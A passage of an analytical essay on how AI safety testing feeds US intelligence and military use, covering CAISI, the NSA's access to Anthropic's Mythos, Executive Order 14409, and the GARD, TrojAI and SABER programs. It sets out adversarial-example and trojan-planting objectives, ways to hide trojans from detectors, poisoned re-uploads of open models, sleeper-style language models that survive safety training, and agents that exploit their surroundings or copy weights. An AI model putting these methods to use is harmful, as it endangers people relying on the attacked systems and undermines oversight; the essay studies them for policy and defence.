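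CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Meanwhile, it took on the foreign assessments and, in March 2026, agreed to help federal agencies measure how well AI tools work for them (Smith, 2026, *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation*). The center also got a $10 million loan over two years. Unless the loan covered all the new work, older subjects probably lost staff time, though the budget totals don't show which ones.

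In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said the center had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match Lutnick's directions and the AI strategy. The new agreements allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across the government may take part. A company that had agreed to safety research in 2024 was therefore working with a center whose job had changed by 2026.

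The center has since moved closer to the White House. The White House had asked staff to report to it informally, according to two former officials cited in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the administration also planned to move three senior officials there, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Neither runs a spy agency, but Trump has put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy.

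This is good evidence that the government redirected CAISI toward national security and competition with China, but weaker evidence that a security partner caused the change, because the published orders came from the White House and the Commerce Department. The request for intelligence on foreign projects matters most for the receiver premise, because if CAISI carries it out, a developer can no longer treat CAISI as purely a safety tester.

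### The British institute

Britain's institute also replaced "safety" with "security" in its name in 2025. Brookings connected the new name with a clearer focus on "national security and crime" and suggested it might mark a turn away from existential risk. UK AISI says it works with developers to help them secure their systems and to give governments a better understanding of AI's risks. The second purpose is broad enough to include a security agency that wants to know what a model can do.

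AISI's interim director came from GCHQ, so in one respect AISI's ties to that agency are closer than CAISI's known ties to the NSA. Information could pass through those ties and through AISI's work with the NCSC, but the director's previous job doesn't show that any has.

The British institute is far larger than CAISI. Transformer reported that it had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, while the Associated Press reported that CAISI's budget was about one-eighth of the British institute's. The two funding comparisons roughly agree if Transformer counted the American loan, and both then imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million a year.

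### Did a narrower remit keep the institutes useful?

Supporters of the American change argue that a testing center with a less ambitious name is better than none. MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, treated the renaming as a continuation of the core mission with bipartisan support. Carvao (2025) instead saw a shift away from long-term risk and public accountability and toward innovation, speed and global competition.

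The early results favor the supporters. In July 2025, a month after the renaming, OpenAI and CAISI began the work on agent security that produced the ChatGPT Agent fix. A year later, the House science committee unanimously advanced a bill that would write the center into law and give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought the center needed closer to $100 million. An institute that kept testing for discrimination might not have won that support from an administration that wanted references to diversity removed from NIST's guidance on AI risk.

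But narrowing its scope did not protect CAISI for long. The White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments. The center appears to have tested Anthropic's Mythos days before the government restricted the model's export, but the findings seem to have had little influence on that decision.

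The British institute, AISI, also changed its name and remained productive. Transformer found that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both listed vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI, its American counterpart. Some American findings may be secret, so this count could understate CAISI's work. Steady funding and influence within government probably matter more to an institute's usefulness than the breadth of its remit.

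### Whether anyone has used the findings for attack

No published account of these tests describes an agency using a CAISI or AISI finding to attack anyone. This is only modestly reassuring, because an agency would keep such an attack secret, and NSA staff could plausibly learn of American findings through the TRAINS task force.

OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent quickly, so an agency had very little time to use the attack on it. The automated system for improving jailbreaks could stay useful much longer, because a government team could adapt it to attack a foreign company's model.

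## The NSA's access to frontier AI models

Nobody has shown that the NSA used a finding from CAISI or AISI, but its use of Anthropic's Claude Mythos is much better documented. Anthropic had withheld the model from the public because of its hacking ability, but in 2026 the NSA obtained it and reportedly began adapting it for use against foreign networks. The case is a good test of the difference premise, which holds that safety work gave the agency something it would not otherwise have had.

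### A model withheld from the public

Anthropic announced the first version, Mythos Preview, in April 2026 and offered it only to selected organizations for defensive use under Project Glasswing. Anthropic named only 12 of the roughly 40 initial organizations, according to Axios' *Scoop*. By June it had widened access to 150 organizations in 15 countries, The Decoder reports. OpenAI similarly restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber to authenticated defenders in the same week that Anthropic withheld Mythos, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Frontier Labs Are Making Access Policy Part of the Model*.

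In June Anthropic followed with Mythos 5, which it also restricted, and Fable 5, a limited version that it released widely.

Glasswing is meant to let defenders search their own systems with the model and fix the flaws they find before attackers get a comparable tool. But restricting access to the model also makes it more valuable to any spy agency that has it, because the agency's targets don't. However, when a Glasswing partner finds a flaw in common software and the maker issues a patch, foreign ministries receive the patch too, and the NSA loses a way in. It is hard to estimate which effect is larger, since that depends on which software the targets run and how quickly they update it.

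### Reports of the NSA's use

In April, two unnamed sources told Axios that the NSA was using Mythos Preview. One said others in the Defense Department were using it too, although the department was then trying to cut Anthropic off in a dispute over contract terms. Axios could not find out what the NSA did with the model. Most other organizations with access were scanning their own systems.

The Financial Times went further in early June, reporting from anonymous sources that Anthropic had sent about half a dozen engineers to the NSA to help the agency use Mythos. Summaries of that report differ on whether the NSA was already using the model for offensive operations. According to The Decoder, it was, and Mythos "could be used" to break into networks in China or Iran. *АНБ готує Anthropic Mythos для використання в кіберопераціях* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news summary, says it is unclear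 whether the engineers or Mythos had an active part in hacking operations. The more cautious version, in which the NSA was preparing Mythos for offensive work, is safer to rely on.

On June 11 Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that Mythos had gotten into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and named the head of the NSA as his source. The official who spoke to the Associated Press later that month said only that the model had found vulnerabilities that quickly. Warner's account was on the record but secondhand. The unnamed official was more precise about what the test showed, but may also have wanted classified networks to look less exposed. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

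Parts of the NSA then lost access to Mythos 5 when the White House restricted it, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on June 24 in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. The administration had lifted the restrictions by late August. Since only parts of the agency lost access, other parts may have been using the older Mythos Preview or a copy on government machines, but this is a guess.

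In August, current and former officials told The New York Times that the NSA was using versions of Mythos experimentally, according to Defense One. The agency was testing the defenses of US military networks and evaluating how well the model identified weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. This fits the cautious reading of the June report, but "experimental" use could include searching a real foreign network for weaknesses, which is usually the first step in breaking into it.

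| Claim | Who supports it | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA wants access to models across the market | Its deputy director, in public | Confirmed |
| Mythos found flaws in classified US systems | Warner, in public; an unnamed official | Strong, though the two disagree about how far the model got |
| The NSA uses Mythos | Unnamed sources of Axios, the Financial Times and The New York Times | Probably true, without official confirmation |
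| About six Anthropic engineers work with the NSA | Unnamed sources of the Financial Times | Plausible, from one newspaper |
| The NSA has attacked foreign networks with Mythos | One summary of the Financial Times report | Unclear |
| Anthropic's engineers take part in operations | Nobody | Unknown |
| The NSA has received an unreleased model under the June executive order | Nobody | Unknown |

The deputy director, Tim Kosiba, was discussing a classified program at a public event, so he could not have settled the last of these. He did not name the companies in talks with the agency or the models it already uses.

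### The text of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. In May he had abandoned a draft under which the government would have asked developers for 90 days' access to their most capable models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Under the final version, the government asks for up to 30 days.

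The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of testing frontier models. NIST, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

The three agencies had 60 days to create a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer may not see its own model's score.

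They also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The word "other" implies that the government is a trusted partner, and the first one. If Anthropic launched another program like Glasswing, the government could have the model a month before the hospitals, banks and software companies in the program. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes the order as reinforcing a state claim to see and assess a model before anyone else.

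Testing might begin even earlier, because someone has to run the benchmark on an unfinished model to find out whether the order covers it. The order sets no time limit for that stage. It also doesn't specify whether the government uses the model through the company's servers or receives a copy, whether the model's safeguards are off, or what happens to the test results after 30 days.

The government's access is subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". The word "use", which WilmerHale's list of the order's protections leaves out, matters most to a developer worried about diversion because it allows the framework to include a purpose limit. A developer and the government could agree, for example, that the NSA may use the model only to measure its abilities and protect American systems. But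 they could also satisfy the clause with a rule about how many employees may log in.

Nothing in the order limits the NSA to defensive use. Most of the specific tasks in the order are defensive, such as protecting military networks and helping rural hospitals get security tools. But its statement of purpose also includes deploying technology "to confront any and all threats" and cultivating America's "advanced AI-enabled capabilities". The order leaves every agency's existing legal authority intact, which for the NSA includes spying on foreign networks. The Congressional Research Service interprets the order as covering assessments of how models might serve both defensive and offensive operations.

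A developer could not sue under the order if the NSA misused a model, because the order creates no enforceable rights. A separate signed agreement might give the developer such rights, depending on its terms.

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agencies finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, but the White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The White House told Semafor that it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic and did not plan to publish the details. The framework was still secret on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

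The framework did not appear to have been released by early December. White House officials met AI companies that month about a separate accord on the companies' internal controls, and Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* mentions no plan to publish the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the "use" clause limits the NSA.

### A directive to acquire the same models

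On June 5, three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which directs the defense and intelligence agencies to "make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to national security professionals", as the Congressional Research Service quotes it. The term "national security professionals" fits people who break into foreign networks as well as people who defend American ones.

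Defense One reports that the directive also calls for "deep, proactive partnerships" with industry and a diverse group of suppliers, so that the government doesn't depend on one company. Kosiba's wish for access to "all the models" is therefore close to official policy.

He also promised that people would "double-, triple-check" that the agency's use of AI complies with the law. These checks may protect Americans from unlawful surveillance, but they do little to limit a model to defensive use, because the NSA can lawfully break into foreign networks.

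The June order and the directive give the NSA conflicting roles in its dealings with developers. It is a tester that decides whether a model is dangerous under the order, but the directive also makes it a customer with instructions to get the best models to its staff quickly. A high score on the hacking benchmark is therefore both evidence of danger and a reason for the NSA to acquire the model.

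### Purchase or diversion

Whether the NSA bought Mythos or diverted it depends on what Anthropic agreed to.

The published evidence suggests that the NSA bought its access. Defense One describes special arrangements between the agency and Anthropic, and The Decoder reports that the Pentagon's ban on the company did not apply to the NSA. The presence of embedded engineers also suggests that Anthropic knew what the agency planned to do. But the contract is not public and might contain undisclosed limits.

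The timing leaves some doubt about whether the NSA diverted the model from its agreed use. In April, one source told Axios that the NSA was among the organizations to which Anthropic had given restricted access, which Anthropic was offering for defense. If the NSA joined on those terms and was preparing attacks by June, its purpose changed after it received the model. That would be diversion if Anthropic believed its engineers were there only to help protect American networks, but not if it agreed to the change.

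The British case is closer to the original worry. Axios reports that the NSA's British counterparts have said they have access to Mythos through AISI, which tests models for safety. Axios does not report what they do with it. Helping AISI test the model or protecting British networks would be the cooperation that AISI exists to arrange. But if GCHQ's offensive staff can use the same access, a model shared for testing could be used in attacks without any sale.

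Safety work contributed to the NSA's interest in one way. Anthropic's tests showed how well Mythos could hack, and by publicly explaining why it was withholding the model, the company told every intelligence service that the model was worth having. But the NSA would surely have noticed a powerful hacking model soon after any release. If Anthropic had put Mythos on open sale, the NSA would have had it along with everyone else.

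As far as public reports show, the difference premise therefore fails for the NSA's use of Mythos. Anthropic supplied the model directly, so safety researchers would not have prevented this use by refusing to test models with the government. People who object to the NSA hacking with Mythos are objecting to Anthropic's choice of customers. Their objection may be sound, but a rule about sharing safety findings would not address it.

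### What early testing adds to a purchase

The NSA can already buy or download advanced AI models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models came out in July, and by August federal customers could get them through a government-approved service. Top open-source models are less than a year behind the frontier, according to Semafor. The White House has excluded open-weight models from the testing program, but the NSA can download them like anyone else.

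Early access would mainly give the NSA more time. If comparable tools take six to 24 months to spread, as Anthropic estimated for Mythos, receiving a model 30 days sooner would lengthen the agency's lead by about 17% in the six-month case and 4% in the 24-month case. The 90 days in the draft order would have lengthened it by 50% and 12.5%, respectively.

These percentages understate the value of the first month, because no outside defender would yet be searching with the same model. Suppose a new model can find a certain router flaw in a day, and trusted partners would need 60 days after receiving the model to find the flaw and get it fixed. The NSA could use the flaw for about 60 days if it got the model at the same time as the partners, or about 90 days if it got the model 30 days earlier. The agency could also spend that month collecting many such flaws, subject to the VEP board's decisions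 about them.

A month of early access would also help the NSA's defensive staff, who could search classified networks for vulnerabilities before anyone else had the tool. This is the best argument for early access, but it depends on the agency fixing what it finds. Limiting access to defensive use would preserve nearly all of that benefit and remove most of the offensive advantage.

Early testing could also give the NSA access to models that their developers won't sell it. An OpenAI employee wrote earlier in 2026 that the company would not work with the NSA for the time being. Such a company might still submit a model under the voluntary framework, expecting a safety test, and so give the NSA temporary use of it. The difference premise is strongest in this case, though a company that later sells to the whole government may find it hard to exclude the NSA.

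Developers may never sell some of their models. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, calls this the "undisclosed-models loophole". It wants developers to disclose any system that matches or exceeds their best on the classified benchmark, whatever its stage of development. Safety researchers have good reason to want this, because it would warn the government about dangerous models that companies use only internally. It would also put the NSA in contact with systems it could not get any other way.

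It is harder to judge how much the NSA gains from testing models with their safeguards off. Testing and hacking both require a model that doesn't refuse, but a company willing to supply the NSA can remove refusals for it as a customer. The agency reportedly got engineers to adapt Mythos, which is probably more useful than 30 days with an unfiltered version. Safeguards-off testing adds most when the developer would sell the agency only the filtered product.

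Benchmark results probably help the NSA least. The agency can run its own tests on any model it has, and it helped to build the classified benchmark, so safety researchers did not give it the test. The scores matter more for unreleased models, because they could help the agency decide which ones to ask for. Developers may also reveal more than scores, since the Congressional Research Service expects participants to face probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-teaming results. A customer would not normally learn these details, which could help someone attack the model or a similar one.

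The government also has a say in which firms get early access as trusted partners, according to Tom's Hardware. The order is meant to protect critical infrastructure this way, but a foreign telephone company that the NSA is spying on would be safer if it could search its own network with the model. The NSA therefore has a conflict of interest over whether to admit that company, much as it did when it advised NIST on random-number generators. Nobody has reported that the NSA has kept a defender out.

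### What has come back to defenders

Testing Mythos on classified American systems found flaws that their administrators could fix. This is useful even if Warner exaggerated how far the model got, because a foreign intelligence service could eventually run a similar model against those systems. The public benefits directly only through whatever the systems protect, unless the same software is used elsewhere and the NSA told the software's maker about the flaws.

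On October 16 the NSA's AI security unit, CISA and CAISSI published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls the guidance the first government effort to help designers and deployers reduce the risks of such agents. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent, without instructions from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that break the limits its operator has set. It advises companies to assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in their surroundings. It also advises them to give agents as few permissions as possible, restrict their network connections, and watch for attempts to copy model weights or plant code that would reopen access later. The NSA may have had useful knowledge to contribute on those last two techniques, which are familiar to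 people who break into networks.

On December 2, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a second warning, this time about cryptography. They announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, though not in a way that posed "an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately urged operators of classified and military networks to move faster to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. In its guidance, the NSA told them to find and remove several methods that the government had not approved.

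Neither publication shows that the NSA's own use of Mythos helped defenders. The December discoveries came from the companies, and the October guidance could have drawn on many sources. The NSA may have reported flaws to software makers without taking public credit, and the government's disclosure totals don't show which tool found each flaw.

The December case also shows how a developer can tell the NSA about a weakness without giving the agency control over it. Days before the warning, Anthropic had published research suggesting that a powerful model might be able to attack lattice cryptography, the basis of some of the new quantum-resistant standards. The company considered the results theoretical, with no practical consequences for current systems. Before publishing, it had shared them with the government and a group of outside cryptographers. Other cipher designers therefore got the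 information around the same time as the NSA, whereas IBM's secrecy about differential cryptanalysis in the 1970s had left designers elsewhere to discover that attack for themselves. It is unclear whether the agencies were referring to Anthropic's research, or whether the other companies that disclosed discoveries also told anyone outside government.

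## Defense-funded research on attacks against AI models

The NSA wants Mythos because it can attack other software, but AI models can be attacked too. Someone who understands how a drone's vision model works may be able to make it miss a truck. Since 2019, US military and intelligence agencies have paid researchers to study attacks on AI models so that American systems can withstand them. This work easily satisfies the usefulness premise, because researchers usually have to build an attack before they can test a defense. Whether attackers learn anything new from it is less clear.

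### Small changes that fool a model

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to behave correctly when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. DARPA (2019), the Defense Department's advanced research agency, gave the example of a visually altered stop sign that a self-driving car's model mistook for a 45 mph speed limit sign, though a human driver would still recognize it.

Let *L*(θ, *x*, *y*) be the model's loss, a number that is large when a model with parameters θ gives a bad answer to an input *x* whose correct answer is *y*. The attacker looks for the small change δ that makes the loss as large as possible:

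max *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The limit ε keeps the change small. For an image, it might mean that no pixel may change by more than 1% of its range. Robust training then looks for the parameters that keep this worst case as mild as possible, averaged over the training examples:

min over θ of the average of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*)]

A linear classifier shows why tiny changes to an image can matter. Suppose it multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the image "truck" if the total is positive and "car" if it is negative. A gray image has 10,000 pixels, with brightness measured from 0 to 1, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The total for this image is +0.5, so the classifier correctly labels it "truck".

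The attacker darkens each positively weighted pixel by 0.01 and brightens every other pixel by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by 0.0001, but 10,000 of them lower it by 1. The score falls to −0.5 and the answer becomes "car", although a person would probably see no difference. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.01.

If each input value to a linear classifier can change by at most ε, the score can fall by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Neural networks are too complicated for such a formula, so their trainers run an attack to find a damaging change, then train the model on the altered input. If the attack is weak, the model will look robust even though a stronger attack could break it, so researchers who want good defenses have to keep inventing better attacks.

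### Behavior planted in advance

A neural trojan is hidden behavior that someone plants in a model and sets off with a chosen input, called the trigger. The trigger might be a colored patch in an image or a phrase in a prompt. Write *A*(*x*) for the input *x* with the trigger added, and *t* for the answer the attacker wants. One way to plant a trojan is to train the model to minimize the average of

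(1 − *p*) × *L*(θ, *x*, *y*) + *p* × *L*(θ, *A*(*x*), *t*)

where *p* is the weight given to the poisoned examples. The first term teaches the model to behave normally, and the second teaches it to answer *t* whenever it sees the trigger. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger, so the model passes them.

The trigger can also be something natural that appears only when the attacker wants it to. IARPA, which funds research for the US spy agencies, gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by whether they are wearing fatigues (IARPA, 2024).

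An attacker plants a trojan in a model before it goes into use. For an adversarial attack, the attacker instead searches for a change to the input that makes a finished, untampered model give a wrong answer. The results can look the same, since a patch on an image can trigger the error in either case.

To test a trojan detector, researchers need models that they know contain trojans, so somebody has to plant them. A thorough test takes hundreds of such models.

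### GARD

DARPA started its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) program in 2019 because existing defenses protected models only against specific attacks chosen in advance. The agency wanted defenses that would work against many kinds of deception, including new ones.

GARD's researchers published much of what they built. DARPA (2021) describes Armory, a testbed for running defenses against known attacks under varied conditions to check that the results hold. Armory draws on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that covers four threats: misleading a model, poisoning its training data, copying the model, and inferring information about its training data. Academics were already sharing the library before GARD funded improvements to it.

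In March 2024 DARPA gave defensive tools from the program to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). DARPA soon started another program because the military still did not know how vulnerable its AI systems were in the field.

### TrojAI

IARPA announced its Trojans in Artificial Intelligence program (TrojAI) in February 2019, began it in 2020 and extended it in 2022. According to the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), TrojAI originally aimed to detect trojans in finished models, especially models important to the intelligence agencies. The extension added the goal of removing trojans.

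Agencies often get models from outside suppliers and cannot inspect the training data, so TrojAI concentrated on examining finished models and mostly excluded finding poisoned examples in datasets. The funder's needs redirected the research slightly, though hospitals and banks also buy models that they did not train.

NIST ran the tests, for which the evaluators built 19,264 models during the program, about half of them with trojans. The models did tasks such as reading street signs, judging the mood of a text, spotting malware and steering an agent through a game. The largest were language models with up to nine billion parameters. Contestants received some of the models to practice on, then submitted their detectors as sealed software packages. NIST ran the detectors on models that contestants had not seen, using machines without internet access.

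Weight analysis and trigger inversion worked best. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, but works less well on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that would set off a trojan, and finding one makes the model suspect. It needs far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues thought it was arguably the most successful method.

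The program's main measure became the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector gives a random trojaned model a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the best result from trigger inversion in some rounds.

| Task | Date of round | Models in the test set | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
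| Judging the mood of a text | March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Finding objects in images | August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Classifying images | September 2022 | 216 | 0.86 |
| Spotting malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Language models | April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

The perfect score for language models is less impressive than it looks because the trojans were easy to find. The evaluators had trained the models on fixed phrases, and a model that had learned the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase as soon as it saw the first word. Still, the score was not luck, since a detector that guessed would have only a 1 in 924 chance of ranking six trojaned and six clean models perfectly.

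The evaluators also tried the four leading detectors on 12 language models whose trojans worked less reliably. All four had scored perfectly in the official round, where every trojan had to work more than 95% of the time. Their results on the new models varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing. This is a serious gap, because an attacker who can try a trigger many times may accept an unreliable trojan. Reese and colleagues consider the security of today's largest language models an unsolved problem.

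Many detectors also failed to generalize. Some that did well in one image round did badly in others, and NIST warns that the scores do not measure a detector's general performance. Clean models caused false alarms because they had learned misleading shortcuts on their own, such as associating cows with grass. The program calls these "natural trojans".

Removing a trojan was harder to verify than finding one, and no method could guarantee that a model was free of trojans. The program scored each attempt at removal as the share of the trojan's success rate it eliminated times the share of the model's accuracy it preserved. An attempt that cut the success rate from 100% to 20% and kept 90% of the accuracy would score 0.72. In an image round, the best method scored above 0.9, while deleting some of the model's weights scored 0.52.

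TrojAI published its training models, many papers and a public leaderboard. NIST also released *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, a collection of models that the evaluators built but left out of the official rounds, in some cases because the models were poorly trained.

### SABER

DARPA announced Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) in January 2025. The program is meant to build a red team that attacks the military's own AI systems to find out how they fail. *SABER*, DARPA's page on the program, says that earlier researchers had mostly tested such attacks in simulations or tidy physical settings, and that nobody had demonstrated them under operational conditions.

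The manager of the SABER program, an Army lieutenant colonel, presented the plan to possible contractors in March 2025. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) describes two nine-month exercises within a 24-month program. In one, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle by degrading its perception. In the other, it tries to make an autonomous drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. The team can combine physical tricks such as camouflage with hacking, radio interference and adversarial inputs, but an attack counts only if it makes the AI itself fail.

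Bastian measures the red team's effectiveness as

*R* = 1 / (*aP* + *bT* + *cC*)

where *a*, *b* and *c* are weights that add up to 1. For the ground vehicle, *P* is its average speed under attack divided by its normal speed. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of preparing the attack, both scaled. The team starts from a baseline and aims to raise *R* by 40% in the last experiment.

If the three weights are equal and *P*, *T* and *C* all start at 0.5, *R* starts at 2, and the team could reach its goal by cutting the attack's time and cost by about 43% each, without slowing the vehicle any further. This makes sense for a test, because a cheap and quick attack is a greater danger to American vehicles than an expensive one. The cuts would also make the attack more attractive to anyone who wanted to use it on someone else's vehicle.

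DARPA's page on SABER reports no results. These would show how much of the academic research on attacks works outside the laboratory.

### Stated purposes and inferred ones

The published goals of GARD and TrojAI are defensive. Bastian's presentation repeatedly uses the term "counter-AI", which usually means operations that deceive, degrade or subvert an opponent's AI systems. His plans include new tactics to carry out an "AI kill chain", a military term for the steps of an attack. But the targets he describes are American systems, and the stated purpose is to assess their weaknesses.

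Offensive use of SABER's tools is an inference from what they can do. The inference is reasonable, since the Defense Department would presumably like to disable enemy drones. Bastian's diagram of the program also marks part of it as classified. That part might include plans for attack, or it might only cover the weaknesses of American vehicles, which would need to stay secret even if the program were purely defensive.

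### What an attacker could gain

DARPA's GARD program probably gave attackers little they didn't already have. Other researchers had published the altered stop sign attack before the program began, and the library of attacks already existed. GARD made the library easier to use, which helps a student or a small company more than an intelligence agency with its own programmers.

Published attacks are also harder to use on an opponent's system than on a researcher's own. The attacker in the linear example knew every weight, but a foreign army won't publish the weights of its targeting model. Its cameras also move through dust and changing light. DARPA's *GARD* notes that attacks need less and less knowledge of the target. Attackers can also develop a change on their own model and try it on the target, because models trained on similar data often make similar mistakes. But they may get only one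 attempt and may not be able to tell whether it worked.

SABER could be more useful to an attacker, because it would show which attacks survive those conditions. Bastian expects the tactics to apply to new battlefield systems, since the ground vehicle and the drone differ in their sensors, movement and viewpoint. If the tactics do apply to new American systems, they probably also apply to some foreign ones. The Pentagon would then have knowledge it could not get from academic papers.

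Trigger inversion, a method used in TrojAI to detect tampered models, can also help attackers. It searches for a patch or phrase that makes a model fail, and it sometimes finds one in a model that nobody has tampered with. The Purdue University team that built a detector for TrojAI's object-detection rounds encountered patches that fooled clean models more than half the time. Such a patch is a false alarm for a defender, but an agency that had obtained an opponent's model could use it as an attack. Most of these methods require a copy of the model, which limits them mainly to stolen models and those that anyone can download.

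The program's trojans for security models are also close to what a hacking agency might want. The evaluators planted trojans in models that detect malware and malicious network traffic, and made sure that a file or message would still be valid after the trigger was added. An intruder who had the trigger for an opponent's detection model could get past that model unnoticed. But the intruder would first have to corrupt the model's training, and TrojAI's experiments do not provide the access needed to do that.

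An intelligence service might get around this by planting a trojan in a model that its target is likely to download. Reese and colleagues describe how someone could take a popular open model, add a trojan and re-upload it under a similar name. A trojan with a secret trigger looks like a "nobody but us" weakness, as Dual EC was, and the same objections apply. Hospitals and companies might download the model too, and anyone who recovered the trigger could use it against them.

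### Detectors and better-hidden trojans

Knowing how detectors work also helps someone hide a trojan. The attacker can run a published detector on a trojaned model, change the trojan if the detector finds it, and repeat until the model passes.

TrojAI's evaluators did some of this work themselves. To make a round on Android malware difficult, they tested existing detection methods on their own trojans. The best method had an AUC of 0.87 overall, but only 0.62 against one way of building the trigger. Another experiment used simple classifiers to detect active trojans from a language model's internal activity. These had an average AUC of 0.998 when the planted response was trained to follow the trigger immediately, and 0.865 when it could appear anywhere later in the text.

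Someone building a trojan could use both results, but defenders need them at least as much, because a detector that misses a whole class of trojans falsely reassures everyone who relies on it. A team from the research institute SRI later scored 0.99 in the Android round. This suggests that a hard test helped defenders catch up, though the score covers the whole round, and results may have been weaker on the trojans that were hardest to detect.

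Academics who had no help from the intelligence agencies were also publishing ways to hide trojans. Reese and colleagues review many of these papers, including one on language models trained to behave well until a trigger appears. The usual safety training failed to remove the hidden bad behavior, and some of it taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely. AI safety researchers have their own reasons to study such models, since a model that deceives its developers might behave similarly. If these researchers had refused to work with IARPA, an attacker would still have had most of the same knowledge.

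### Open research and reusable tools

According to MeriTalk, GARD's manager defended publishing its tools by comparing the field to cryptography, where letting outsiders attack designs has improved them. Dual EC supports his argument, since outsiders found its possible back door by studying the published design. Publishing research also makes it less valuable to an agency that wants to use it for attacks. If a hospital, a foreign ministry and the NSA can all read the same paper, the NSA gains no secret advantage from it, although the hospital may be slower to act on it.

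Soldiers also need to know whether their equipment works. A drone that mistakes a bus for a tank could kill the passengers, and an enemy who knew how could cause that mistake deliberately. DARPA quotes Bastian as saying of enemies who combine several kinds of attack, "We certainly want to get in front of that issue." The military already fields AI without knowing how it fails under attack, so a researcher who refuses to help test it might leave a dangerous system in use.

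These are good reasons for the tests, but they don't determine how the tools will be used afterward. In *Future Program* (2025), the first public notice about SABER, DARPA asked for a toolkit that future red teams across the Defense Department and the wider government could use. Bastian wants the toolkit to include an automated agent that receives information about a target system and recommends the attacks most likely to work. Such an agent could analyze a captured foreign drone as easily as an American one.

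Academic research is supposed to feed directly into this toolkit. Bastian plans to keep adding new techniques from research partners and to give them feedback from the exercises. In Tech Briefs' *Meet SABER*, a video about the program, DARPA says the aim is to bring academic successes in attacking AI into operational settings. The program is therefore designed so that a published attack can reach a military red team, and using it to test American equipment is not diversion. Diversion would begin if researchers shared a technique for those tests and the military then used it against someone else's equipment.

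The openness argument is much weaker for SABER than for GARD or TrojAI. DARPA can't publish a working attack on a drone that American soldiers are using, so civilian operators of similar drones may never learn of the weakness it exploits. A researcher who has already published an attack changes little by refusing to work on SABER, because the red team can read the paper. A researcher who brings an unpublished technique, or spends two years making attacks work in the field, gives the military much more that it could later use offensively.

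## Bioweapon-uplift tests under the Biological Weapons Convention

American forces could lawfully use an attack developed under SABER against an enemy's drones, but they may not use biological weapons against anyone. The United States gave up its germ warfare program in 1969 and later signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons entirely. No American agency therefore has an acknowledged offensive use for findings about pathogens, so the receiver premise is false for biology, at least on paper.

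To test whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, a government may have to do some of the same work a weapon maker would do. Other governments then have to decide whether to believe its explanation for that work.

### What Article I bans

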